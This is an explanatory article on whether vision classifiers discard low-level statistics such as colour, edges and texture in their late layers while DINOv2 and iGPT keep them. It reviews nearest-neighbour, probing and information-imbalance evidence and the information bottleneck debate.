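# Do image classifiers discard low-level image statistics in their final layers while self-supervised and generative models keep them?

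## What the question means: layers, image statistics and four senses of keeping information

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "spaniel" or "teapot", to a photograph. It has a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called that layer's representation of the image. Researchers study these representations to find out what the network has extracted from the image by a given layer. Engineers also use them as input to other systems, after removing the part of the trained network that picks the label.

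A spaniel on a lawn and a spaniel on a sofa get the same label, so a classifier could drop the background colour without lowering its score. Background colour is a low-level image statistic, a property that a short program can compute from the pixels without recognising anything. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, reported that classifiers largely stop grouping images by such statistics in their last layers, while two networks that learn without labels, DINOv2 and iGPT, continue to. Whether the classifiers have thereby discarded the information depends on which of at least four meanings of "discard" is used, and these meanings require different experiments.

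### How an image becomes a stack of representations

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. An image of the common size of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a classifier whose first-layer filters are 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels under them and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The network then sets negative values to zero and, in some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling), which shrinks the map. The next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of maps.

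The maps get smaller and more numerous with depth. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions, according to the layer sizes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The network then averages each map over its 49 positions, leaving 2,048 numbers for the whole image. If a map responds to grass, its average still reflects how much grass the image contains, but not where it is.

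Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of individual feature maps back into pixels. They found corners and edge-colour combinations in layer 2, textures in layer 3, parts such as dog faces in layer 4 and whole objects in layer 5. This sequence became the standard account of what a classifier does, although one of their layer-5 maps responded to the grass behind the objects.

The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches instead. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a token, the list of numbers that the layers then process, and adds a code for the patch's position. It also adds one extra token, the class token, which starts out identical for every image. In each layer, every token first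 takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, a step called self-attention, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. A small network then processes each token separately. Unlike a convolutional filter, which covers only its own neighbourhood, self-attention can connect opposite corners of the image from the first layer on.

ViT-Large, a standard size, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. With 197 tokens, its last layer holds 197 × 1,024 = 201,728 numbers, more than the image. The classifier on top uses only the 1,024 numbers of the class token. So "the final layer" of a transformer may mean all the tokens, their average or the class token alone. The patch tokens could well hold the colour of a lawn even if it is missing from the class token.

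### Training objectives

The same architecture can learn from different tasks. In classification, people supply a label for every training image, the network gives each possible label a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct label.

Joint-embedding methods need no labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SimCLR, which makes two views of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. It trains the network to give the two views matching representations that differ from those of other photographs. SimCLR compares the representations after passing them through a projector, a small extra network discarded after training.

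Self-distillation is a variant that uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. In DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*), the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a different view of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Its successor, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), adds a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student.

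That second task is a form of masked image modelling. The best-known version is MAE. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches and trained an encoder and a small decoder to predict the missing pixel values. They then dropped the decoder and kept the encoder.

Next-pixel prediction treats an image like text, as a sequence. Chen, Radford and colleagues trained iGPT this way in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They shrank images to between 32 and 64 pixels a side, reduced the colours to a palette of 512 and had the network predict each pixel from all those before it, row by row. iGPT has no separate encoder, so to get a representation from it, one has to choose a layer and average its activations over the positions.

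Diffusion models learn to remove noise. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the standard method: a fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to an image step by step until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the steps, often by predicting the noise. The trained network can then generate new images from pure noise.

These tasks require a network to carry forward different information, and Mahaut and Baroni favour the training objective as the explanation for their result.

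### What the low-level measures compute

Mahaut and Baroni used three measures, each giving one number per image. Edge density was the share of pixels marked by a Canny edge detector, which finds abrupt changes in brightness. They measured colour warmth by comparing the red and blue channels and averaging over the image. Texture complexity, which is low for a clear sky and high for a gravel path, was the standard deviation of the output of a Sobel filter, which estimates how steeply brightness changes at each pixel.

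These three measures are deliberately crude. The warmth measure ignores the green channel, so it captures only part of the perceived colour of a lawn. Edge density and texture complexity both derive from changes in brightness, so a network that tracks one will often seem to track the other. None of the three records where anything is in the image, so a photograph and its mirror image get the same scores.

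### Four ways to keep the colour of a lawn

When a network processes a photograph of a dog on a green lawn, saying that a late layer "has kept the lawn's colour" might mean any of the four things in the table.

| Sense | What has to be true | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Some decoder, however complex, can work out the lawn's colour from the layer | Rebuild the image from the layer, or train a multi-layer decoder |
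| Linearly readable | A weighted sum of the layer's numbers is enough to predict the colour | Train a linear probe on the frozen layer |
| Prominent | Pictures with similar green backgrounds lie close together in the layer | Look up nearest neighbours, or compare distances between images |
| Used | The network's output changes when someone turns the lawn brown | Edit or cover part of the image and watch the output |

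Nearest neighbours and linear probes can lead to different conclusions about what a layer keeps. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 10 for a dog and 0 for any other animal, and the second is 1 for a green background and 0 for any other background. A dog on a lawn is then (10, 1), a dog on sand (10, 0) and a goose on a lawn (0, 1). The dog on the lawn is at distance 1 from the dog on sand and distance 10 from the goose. Its nearest neighbours will be dogs on any background, so someone who looked only at neighbours would conclude that the layer had discarded the background. A linear probe would still detect the green background without error, because the second number encodes it directly.

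If we multiply the second number by 100, the goose on the lawn is still 10 away but the dog on the sand is 100 away, so an image's nearest neighbours now share its background. The layer still holds the same information. If the network picks its label from the first number alone, repainting the lawn doesn't change the label in either version. The colour can therefore be readable, and even prominent, without being used.

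Information can also be recoverable without being linearly readable. Suppose two numbers in a layer are each +1 or −1, and the lawn is green exactly when their signs agree. No weighted sum of the two separates green from brown, but a decoder that multiplies them identifies the color every time.

Trained networks show such gaps too, at least for object class. Caron and colleagues scored the same frozen features on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using both a linear classifier and a vote among the labels of the nearest stored images.

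| ResNet-50 trained by | Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| SimCLR | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 67.5% |

In the two self-supervised networks, a weighted sum can pick up some class information that does not determine which images lie close together. In the classifier the two scores coincide, as expected for the one property it was trained on. The lawn's colour in a classifier might be like object class in SimCLR, readable but not very prominent, and nearest neighbours cannot show whether it is.

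Keeping information in one sense can imply keeping it in another, though the reverse need not hold. A vote among neighbours is a decoder, so a property prominent enough for neighbours to predict is also recoverable. If turning the lawn brown changes the label, information about that change must have passed through every layer on the way to the output. Zeiler and Fergus ran an early test of how changes to an image affect the label by sliding a grey square over photographs and recording the classifier's answer. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball", for the ball also in the picture. A self-supervised encoder doesn't output a label, so the same test needs a classifier on top, and the result depends partly on that classifier.

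A correlation between breed and background can confound the first three tests. Sporting dogs, for example, tend to appear on grass. A layer that encoded only the breed would still let a probe guess the background better than chance, and would still place images with lawns near each other. Images in which animal and background vary independently give cleaner evidence.

### The data-processing inequality

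One general fact limits what can happen between layers. Write C for the colour of the lawn, L for a layer and L′ for the next one. Since the network computes L′ from L and from nothing else, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(C; L′) ≤ I(C; L)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, and if the colour cannot be recovered from one layer, it cannot be recovered from any later layer.

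The inequality does not describe how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw image file. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time. In their measurements on ResNet-50, linear probes for object class misclassified 99% of images from the input pixels and 31% at the last block, even though the information about class cannot have increased between the two.

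Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted decoders and ask how much the layer helps the best of them:

I_V(L → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | L)

H_V(C) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer) that a decoder in V can reach without seeing the layer, and H_V(C | L) is the lowest it can reach when it sees the layer. If V contains every possible decoder, their difference equals mutual information, and the data-processing inequality applies. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, the difference equals the R² of linear regression up to a scale factor, and computation can increase it. In the paper's example, decrypting a message adds no information when every decoder is allowed, but adds a great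 deal when only linear ones are. "Recoverable" and "linearly readable" are therefore the same measurement with different decoders allowed. The formula does not cover prominence, which depends on distances, or use, which depends on what the rest of the network does.

The inequality allows a later layer to hold as much information as an earlier one, so depth alone doesn't prove that information was lost. It also applies only to complete layers, not to parts of them such as the class token of a vision transformer. That token starts out the same for every image, so it contains nothing about the lawn until attention copies information into it from the patches. A study that follows the class token through the network may find that information about the lawn's colour increases in all four senses, without contradicting the inequality.

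A network can still lose a lot of information between neighbouring layers. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues trained small non-linear decoders to detect which alterations had been applied to an image, using the representation just before the projector or just after it. Training had pushed the projector's output to change little under these alterations.

| What the decoder had to tell | Guessing | Before projector | After projector |
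|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation could be decoded only at chance after SimCLR's projector, a small network, while the difference between colour and greyscale remained almost fully decodable. An answer about SimCLR's "final layers" therefore depends on which side of the projector is measured and which property is tested. Even the near-chance scores do not show that the information is gone. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) shows that what a trained decoder extracts is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a stronger decoder might find more.

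## What nearest neighbours show in four vision models

Mahaut and Baroni examined which images lie close together at each depth of a network, so their evidence concerns how prominent low-level statistics are in the network's representations. They did not train a decoder to recover colour or edge density from the late layers, so their results cannot establish whether that information is gone.

One example is a photograph of a goose on grass. Its nearest neighbours among 100,000 images were found using the second layer, a middle layer and the penultimate layer of each network. In the second layers, the neighbours were lawns and animals with backgrounds of a matching colour. By the middle layers, DINOv2 returned only birds, while both classifiers still returned a photograph of two ultimate frisbee players. In the penultimate layers, every network except iGPT found the right species of bird,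 on slightly more varied backgrounds.

The study's main comparison uses four networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows several features from transformers.

| Network | Architecture | Training objective | Parameters (learned weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | Transformer | Classification | 304 million |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | Classification | 350 million |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-distillation | 1,136 million |
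| iGPT | Transformer | Next-pixel prediction | 1,362 million |

### Grouping by edges, colour and texture

To test more than single examples, Mahaut and Baroni ranked photographs separately by edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity. They took the top, middle and bottom 100 from each ranking, which gave 900 images in nine categories. At each layer, they found the 10 nearest neighbours of an image and counted how many shared its category. A very warm-coloured image scores 50% if five of its 10 neighbours are also very warm-coloured.

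Neighbours picked at random would score 15.2%. This is higher than the 11% expected if every image belonged to exactly one category (99 of the 899 other images), probably because some images belong to two. For example, a photograph with very many edges is likely to also have a rough texture.

In the early layers of all four networks, the score was above 48%, about three times chance. iGPT peaked at 51% in its middle layer and stayed near that level to the end, and DINOv2 also remained fairly stable. In ViT-L and ConvNeXt-XL, the score fell with depth. The claim that classifiers discard low-level statistics in their final layers is based on this result.

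The contrast is less clear when the paper's appendix breaks the scores down by property. Both classifiers declined on colour, edges and texture, while DINOv2 held steady on all three. iGPT started far below the other networks on edges and texture, then rose, but in the late layers it scored barely higher than the classifiers on either property. Since iGPT's overall score was above 48% from the start, colour must have contributed much of it. Grouping by colour was high in all four networks and highest in iGPT.

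iGPT's low start on edges and texture may have a mundane cause. Hugging Face's *ImageGPT (large-sized model)*, the description that accompanies the public release of this network, gives its input size as 32 by 32 pixels, the smallest used for iGPT. At that size, the pebbles of a gravel path blur together. A Canny detector run on the original photograph would still find their edges, but iGPT never receives them. Colour warmth, an average over the whole image, survives the shrinking almost intact. In the iGPT paper, Chen and colleagues describe the 512-colour palette as encoding colour faithfully. So iGPT's strong grouping by colour and weak grouping by edges could come partly from its input format, whatever the effect of predicting pixels.

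DINOv2 is the better example of a network that keeps all three properties prominent. For each, its share of matching neighbours stayed within 5% of the initial value "until the late layers". The share could have changed more at the very end, although Mahaut and Baroni elsewhere describe DINOv2 as preserving edge and colour properties to the end.

The choice of images also limits what the score can detect. Two-thirds of the categories come from the extremes of a ranking, where images differ widely. A layer could separate a clear sky from a gravel path and still mix up two lawns of slightly different texture. Six of the nine categories test edge density or texture complexity, which overlap.

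### Grouping by meaning

A network could stop grouping images by colour because it has started to group them by something else. Mahaut and Baroni tested for this with ManyNames, a collection of photographs in which many people have named the same object. For a pair of images, they divided the number of names the two shared by the number of different names given to either, a ratio called the Jaccard index. If one image has the names "dog", "spaniel" and "puppy" and the other has "dog", "puppy" and "hound", they share two names out of four, so the index is 0.5.

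They computed the index for 50 randomly chosen images and the 10 nearest neighbours of each. It rose with depth in ViT-L, ConvNeXt-XL and DINOv2, but stayed low in iGPT, where it peaked in the middle layers. DINOv2's final-layer neighbours thus matched in meaning while still scoring high on low-level similarity.

A network can do both. Among 100,000 photographs there may be plenty of geese on grass, so an image's nearest neighbours can match it in species and in background. However, Mahaut and Baroni measured the two kinds of grouping on different sets of images, so their scores do not show how often the same neighbour matched in both ways. Fifty images is also a small sample, enough to show a broad trend but not small differences between networks.

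Other measurements match the nearest-neighbour results on where semantic grouping is strongest. Mahaut and Baroni trained linear probes on three more image collections and found that accuracy declined from about halfway through iGPT but kept rising through the other three models. Chen and colleagues had already found that iGPT's middle layers were best for classification when they introduced the model.

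### Information imbalance

The low-level score depends on a property chosen in advance. To compare whole representations without choosing one, Mahaut and Baroni used information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced for data in general in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*. It tests whether images that are close together in one representation, A, are also close together in another, B.

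For each image, one finds its nearest neighbour in A. One then sorts all the other images by their distance from the original image in B and notes the position of that neighbour in the list. Position 1 means that it is the nearest neighbour in B too. With N images, the information imbalance is approximately

Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × (mean rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A)

Suppose N is 10,000. If the nearest neighbours in A have a mean rank of 50 in B, the imbalance is 2 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.01, and A predicts B's neighbourhoods very well. If A and B are unrelated, A's nearest neighbours are scattered evenly through B's ranking, so their mean rank is about 5,000 and the factor of 2 brings the imbalance to 1. Mahaut and Baroni found that the variation in imbalance between random subsets of their images stopped shrinking beyond about 10,000 images.

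The measure can give different values in the two directions. For example, a set of 1,000 dog photographs might cover 10 breeds and 10 backgrounds, with 10 photographs of each combination. A records breed and background and weights differences in them equally, while B records only breed. Ties are broken at random.

An image's nearest neighbour in A has the same breed and background. In B, that neighbour can fall anywhere among the 99 other dogs of the breed, so its mean rank is 50 and Δ(A→B) is 0.10. An image's nearest neighbour in B is a random dog of the same breed, usually on a different background. In A, a dog of the same breed on a different background is no closer than a dog of another breed on the same background. The nearest neighbour from B therefore has a mean rank of about 91 in A, and Δ(B→A) is about 0.18. A predicts B better than B predicts A because A also arranges the images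 by background.

If A instead keeps the background but gives it so little weight that any difference in breed outweighs it, the 99 dogs of the same breed take the first 99 places in A as well, and Δ(B→A) drops to 0.10. The asymmetry disappears, although A still records every background without error. Glielmo and colleagues show a geometric version of this effect with random points in three dimensions, where the spread along the third axis is a tenth of that along the other two. The full data and the data without the third coordinate were practically equivalent under information imbalance, even though the third coordinate could be read directly from the full data.

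So information imbalance, despite its name, is also a measure of prominence. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) connects it mathematically to mutual information, but only to a restricted form that depends on how ranks among nearest neighbours in one space constrain ranks in the other. A property with almost no effect on distances therefore contributes very little to the measure.

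Among the four networks, layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best. The late layers of DINOv2 were an exception in one direction, because they contained structure that ViT-L and ConvNeXt-XL predicted poorly. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that some of this structure consists of edge and colour properties, which fits with DINOv2's stable low-level score.

Other properties could produce the same asymmetry. For an image of a vodka martini, DINOv2's nearest neighbours tended to be photographs taken from above, while ConvNeXt's showed various types of cocktail glass. Camera angle is neither a class label nor one of the three low-level statistics. Removing the variation associated with edges and colour from DINOv2's late layers and measuring the imbalance again could show how much they contribute, but Mahaut and Baroni did not report such a test.

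Acevedo and colleagues used the same measure to locate semantic grouping more directly. They formed 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object, such as two accordions. One photograph from each pair went into the first space and the other into the second. If the accordion's nearest neighbour in the first space was a piano, for example, they checked how near that piano's partner was to the other accordion in the second space. Two photographs of the same class generally differ in background and lighting, so the imbalance is low only if a layer arranges images by what they show.

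| Network and layer | Information imbalance | Equivalent mean rank among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, last layer | about 0.35 | 175 |
| iGPT, 42% of the way through | about 0.65 | 325 |
| iGPT, last layer | about 0.85 | 425 |
| Shuffled pairs | about 1 | 500 |

By the end of iGPT, then, semantic grouping is close to what shuffled pairs would give. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that, near its output, iGPT probably returns to features useful for predicting pixels. They did not measure those features, and Mahaut and Baroni's breakdown supports the idea only in part. Grouping by edges and texture rises with depth in iGPT, but it starts low and ends barely above the classifiers' level.

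### Why a falling score need not mean lost information

The decline in ViT-L and ConvNeXt-XL could mean that the networks erased colour, or only that class came to dominate the distances, as in the earlier example of the dog and the goose on a lawn.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that information can become harder to read out at one layer without being lost. Mahaut and Baroni trained a linear probe at every layer to recognise a single ImageNet class. For "pizza" in ConvNeXt-XL, accuracy reached 100% at an early layer, fell to 50% for a few layers and later jumped back to 100%. By the data-processing inequality, the information that made pizza recognisable must have passed through the layers where the probe failed. Some of the jumps may be noise, because the probes were tested on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set, or about five images per class. But iGPT and ViT-L gave smoother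 curves under the same conditions, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Clipping or rescaling activations can also change which images count as neighbours, even when it removes very little information. Transformers produce a few activations so large that they can dominate the distance between two images. In a later study with the same measure, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) clipped the transformers' activations at the 95th percentile before looking for neighbours.

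The correlation between class and background can raise the low-level score even in a layer that groups images only by class. But it cannot easily explain the gap between DINOv2 and the classifiers, because the classifiers' late layers also group images by class, which should raise their scores in the same way.

The networks may also have seen the test photographs during training. The photographs came from ImageNet-21K, and *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) notes that this collection of 14,197,122 images had no official training and validation sets. That paper set aside 50 images per class for validation, but a network trained on the original collection could have learned from them. DINOv2 very likely did, since Oquab and colleagues included 14,197,086 images from the same collection in its training data. Any classifier trained on the full collection would have seen the test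 images with their labels. Classifiers tend to group their training images by class more tightly than new ones, so the decline in the low-level score might be smaller on unfamiliar photographs.

### Mahaut and Baroni's explanation and the alternatives

Mahaut and Baroni think differences in training objective may explain the pattern. iGPT is trained to predict the next pixel, which usually depends more on the pixels around it than on what the image shows, so low-level properties remain useful in its final layers. A classifier can choose the label without them once it has enough semantic information. They argue that the discriminative part of DINOv2's training, which requires the network to tell images apart, favours details beyond the class.

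The account of classifiers explains why they could drop low-level properties without harming their performance, but not why they would, since keeping a property that doesn't affect the output wouldn't reduce accuracy either. Some additional pressure in training would have to remove the property or shrink its effect on distances.

For DINOv2, there are more specific possible explanations than discrimination in general. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of this family of methods, reports that DINOv2 uses separate output networks for its image-level and patch-level tasks, and that its advantage over models trained with text is especially large in segmentation and depth estimation, which need detail about each part of an image. Oquab and colleagues also added the KoLeo regulariser, which penalises the network when the class tokens of different images in a batch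 lie too close together. This penalty would be high if all spaniels ended up at nearly the same point, so something has to distinguish one spaniel from another, and the background is an obvious possibility. No one has tested whether KoLeo keeps DINOv2's low-level score up.

Mahaut and Baroni also suggest that DINOv2 can keep more because it is the largest network with the widest hidden layers. But their own list of models shows that iGPT is larger, with 1,362 million parameters to DINOv2's 1,136 million. Their broader point about capacity is still reasonable, because DINOv2 and iGPT each have more than three times as many parameters as either classifier. Grouping the models by size would therefore produce the same two groups as grouping them by objective.

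Architecture alone cannot explain which networks lost their low-level grouping. That grouping declined in ViT-L, a transformer, and in ConvNeXt-XL, a convolutional network, but not in DINOv2 or iGPT, which are also transformers. Architecture did affect how representations changed from layer to layer, abruptly in ConvNeXt-XL and more gradually in the transformers.

Training data is harder to rule out. DINOv2 was trained on LVD-142M, a curated set of 142 million images, about ten times the size of ImageNet-21K. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of training data from the effects of training objective and network size.

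The paper's appendix includes networks that would allow a much closer comparison:

| Trained to classify | Trained without labels | Architecture | Parameters, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | DINOv3-L | Transformer | 304 million |
| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3-ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million |
| ConvNeXt-XL | ConvNeXt V2 | Convolutional, with slight changes in V2 | 350 million |

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, trained on far more data, and ConvNeXt V2 learns by masked image modelling. Mahaut and Baroni compared these additional networks using information imbalance but did not run the low-level test on them. They found that the two ConvNeXt networks trained without labels changed more smoothly from layer to layer than the classifiers, and said further tests were needed to show whether the amount of data or the training method was responsible. Model size made little difference to the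 overall pattern among DINOv3 transformers but a large difference among ConvNeXt classifiers. If DINOv3-L kept its low-level score through its final layer, as DINOv2 did, size could no longer explain the contrast with ViT-L, although the training data would still differ. Other researchers have made similar matched comparisons with different measures.

### A follow-up with textures

In the closest follow-up, published in July 2026, De Paolis and colleagues reached a different conclusion about why networks differ. They compared DINOv2 and iGPT with VGG-19 (an older convolutional classifier) and the image encoder of CLIP (a transformer trained to match pictures with captions). They tested whether a network arranges photographs of textures in the same way as simplified copies of those photographs, and did not repeat the low-level score.

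The originals were 5,640 photographs in 47 categories, such as "braided". For each photograph, three algorithms generated synthetic copies that preserved progressively less:

- The Gatys algorithm kept the colours and much of the appearance by matching correlations between the feature maps of VGG-19.
- The Portilla–Simoncelli algorithm produced a grey image with the same statistics of brightness patterns at several scales and orientations.
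- The Victor–Conte algorithm produced a pattern of black and white squares that matched the original in a single statistic of neighbouring pixels.

The researchers then computed the information imbalance between the originals and each set of copies in both directions, averaged the two values and subtracted the average from 1, so a high score means similar neighbourhoods. In CLIP, the score was at least 0.9 among the originals and the first two kinds of copy, and about 0.35 when one set consisted of black and white squares. DINOv2 and iGPT showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, the highest score for any pair was about 0.1. The Portilla–Simoncelli copies have no colour and little recognisable content, so the three transformers must have layers in which brightness statistics strongly influence the distances between textures.

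De Paolis and colleagues concluded that architecture may be the main factor, because the three transformers behaved alike despite their different objectives. But VGG-19 was both the only convolutional network and the only one trained on class labels, so either difference could explain the result. Testing a transformer trained on labels, such as ViT-L, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The networks' features also may not have been comparable, because the researchers averaged each transformer's tokens over all positions but apparently did not average VGG-19's feature maps. If those maps kept their positions, a synthetic copy with the same pattern in different places would lie far from its original even when the statistics matched. This might explain why VGG-19 did so poorly on the Gatys copies, even though the algorithm had generated them to match VGG-19's own feature correlations.

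These values also come from each network's best-matching layers, whatever their depth, so they have little bearing on final layers. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, De Paolis and colleagues compared depths by training linear probes to identify the texture category from an early, a middle and a deep layer. iGPT did best in the middle layer, while CLIP, DINOv2 and VGG-19 did best in the deep one. VGG-19's deep layer is convolutional and comes before the fully connected layers that lead to the label. A category such as "braided" is partly semantic and differs from Mahaut and Baroni's texture complexity, but linear probes could still identify texture categories at that depth in a classifier trained to recognise objects.

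## What each training objective requires a network to keep

Mahaut and Baroni attribute the contrast between the classifiers and the other two networks mainly to their training objectives. To judge that explanation, it helps to know which image properties each objective requires a network to keep and which are optional. For a simple enough image, we can count these requirements in bits.

Suppose an image has five patches. Every patch shows the same animal, a dog or a goose (1 bit), on the same background, which comes in four colours (2 bits). Each patch also has its own speckle, either light or dark (1 bit per patch, 5 bits in all). All 256 combinations are equally likely, so it takes 8 bits to identify an image. The table gives the least information a network must keep to reach the lowest possible loss.

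| Training objective | Class | Colour | Speckles | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Joint embedding of separate crops | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Joint embedding of crops with randomised colours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Predicting the next patch | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Predicting hidden patches from visible ones | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Reconstructing the whole image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 bits |

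These minimums apply to the layer from which the network computes its answer. Earlier layers must hold at least as much information, by the data-processing inequality, and any layer may hold more than the minimum.

### Classification

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Write X for the image, Y for its label and T for the layer from which the network computes the probabilities. The average loss then splits into three parts:

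average loss = H(Y | X) + [I(X; Y) − I(T; Y)] + M

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the whole image, for example because the photograph is blurred. The bracketed term is the information about the label that is in the image but not in the layer. M is the extra loss from computing the wrong label probabilities from the layer. Training can reduce only the bracketed term and M. When the bracketed term reaches zero, the layer is a sufficient statistic for the label.

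This formula has no term for how much other information the layer holds. In the example, the loss can reach zero whether the layer holds only the dog-or-goose bit or all 8 bits. A classifier can therefore drop the colour of the lawn without raising the cross-entropy, but doing so doesn't lower it either.

In real photographs, colour can be evidence for the label. If an animal is too blurred to identify, grass behind it makes a dog more likely, and a network that ignored the grass would have a slightly higher loss. Some labels, such as lemon and lime, depend directly on colour. So sufficiency for the label rules out only the low-level statistics that add nothing to what the rest of the layer reveals about the label.

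### The information bottleneck

A stronger theory holds that training removes whatever the label doesn't need. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, compared the layers of trained networks with an ideal called the minimal sufficient statistic. Of all the representations that contain everything the image reveals about the label, this is the one with the least information about the image. Because an exact one rarely exists, they used an approximation, the information bottleneck, which minimises

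I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The number β sets how many bits about the image a bit about the label is worth. With β = 2, the example gives these values:

| What the layer holds | Lowest cross-entropy | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 |
| Class | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Class and colour | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| The whole image | 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

Cross-entropy scores three of the four layers equally, while the information bottleneck scores one layer highest, the one that discards colour. But engineers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, so the theory needs evidence that ordinary training still ends up near the bottleneck's optimum.

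Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated mutual information in small networks with up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. The networks learned to sort 4,096 patterns into two classes. Each unit applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For the estimate, they divided this range into 30 bins and recorded only which bin each unit's value fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases in training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random samples of the data. They also believed the compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

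### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and got the same compression. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function common in image classifiers that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training.

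A single unit that multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh shows why. As the weight grows during training, most outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, leaving about 1 bit of measured information. With ReLU, half of the outputs are zero, but the positive ones spread out as the weight grows, so the measured information increases.

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks using all the data at each step of gradient descent, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. Compression didn't reliably accompany good performance on new data, since some networks compressed but overfitted, and others performed well without compressing.

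The argument became heated, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a reply saying that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that mutual information itself was a large part of the problem. A tanh network without internal noise sends different inputs to different outputs for almost any choice of weights. Each layer's output therefore still determines which of the 4,096 patterns went in, and the true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training. Two patterns may end up close enough to share a bin, but they remain distinct. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the apparent compression faded and the estimates approached 12 bits.

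They concluded that the binned estimate had tracked clustering, in which patterns of the same class move closer together during training and more of them share a bin. To study this with a well-defined quantity, they added a little Gaussian noise to every unit. The mutual information then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of clusters still distinguishable despite the noise. This quantity fell when classes clustered and rose when they spread out. The networks still worked normally, making about 50 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits with or without mild noise.

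Much of the evidence for compression thus concerns how prominent information is. When images of the same class crowd together, a binned estimate of information falls, and Mahaut and Baroni's score for grouping by colour would fall too. A decoder might still recover the colour despite either result. However, the proof that nothing is lost covers only activation functions that always increase, such as tanh. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so a network that uses it can give two different images the same representation.

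Later work has not settled how general compression is. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ReLU networks with the same settings compressed from some random starting weights but not from others, and an average over 50 starts showed no distinct phases. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory and finds compression phases with five activation functions. That result depends on a new measure of complexity, introduced because the old one is constant or infinite in networks without noise, so the result can't show that ordinary mutual information falls.

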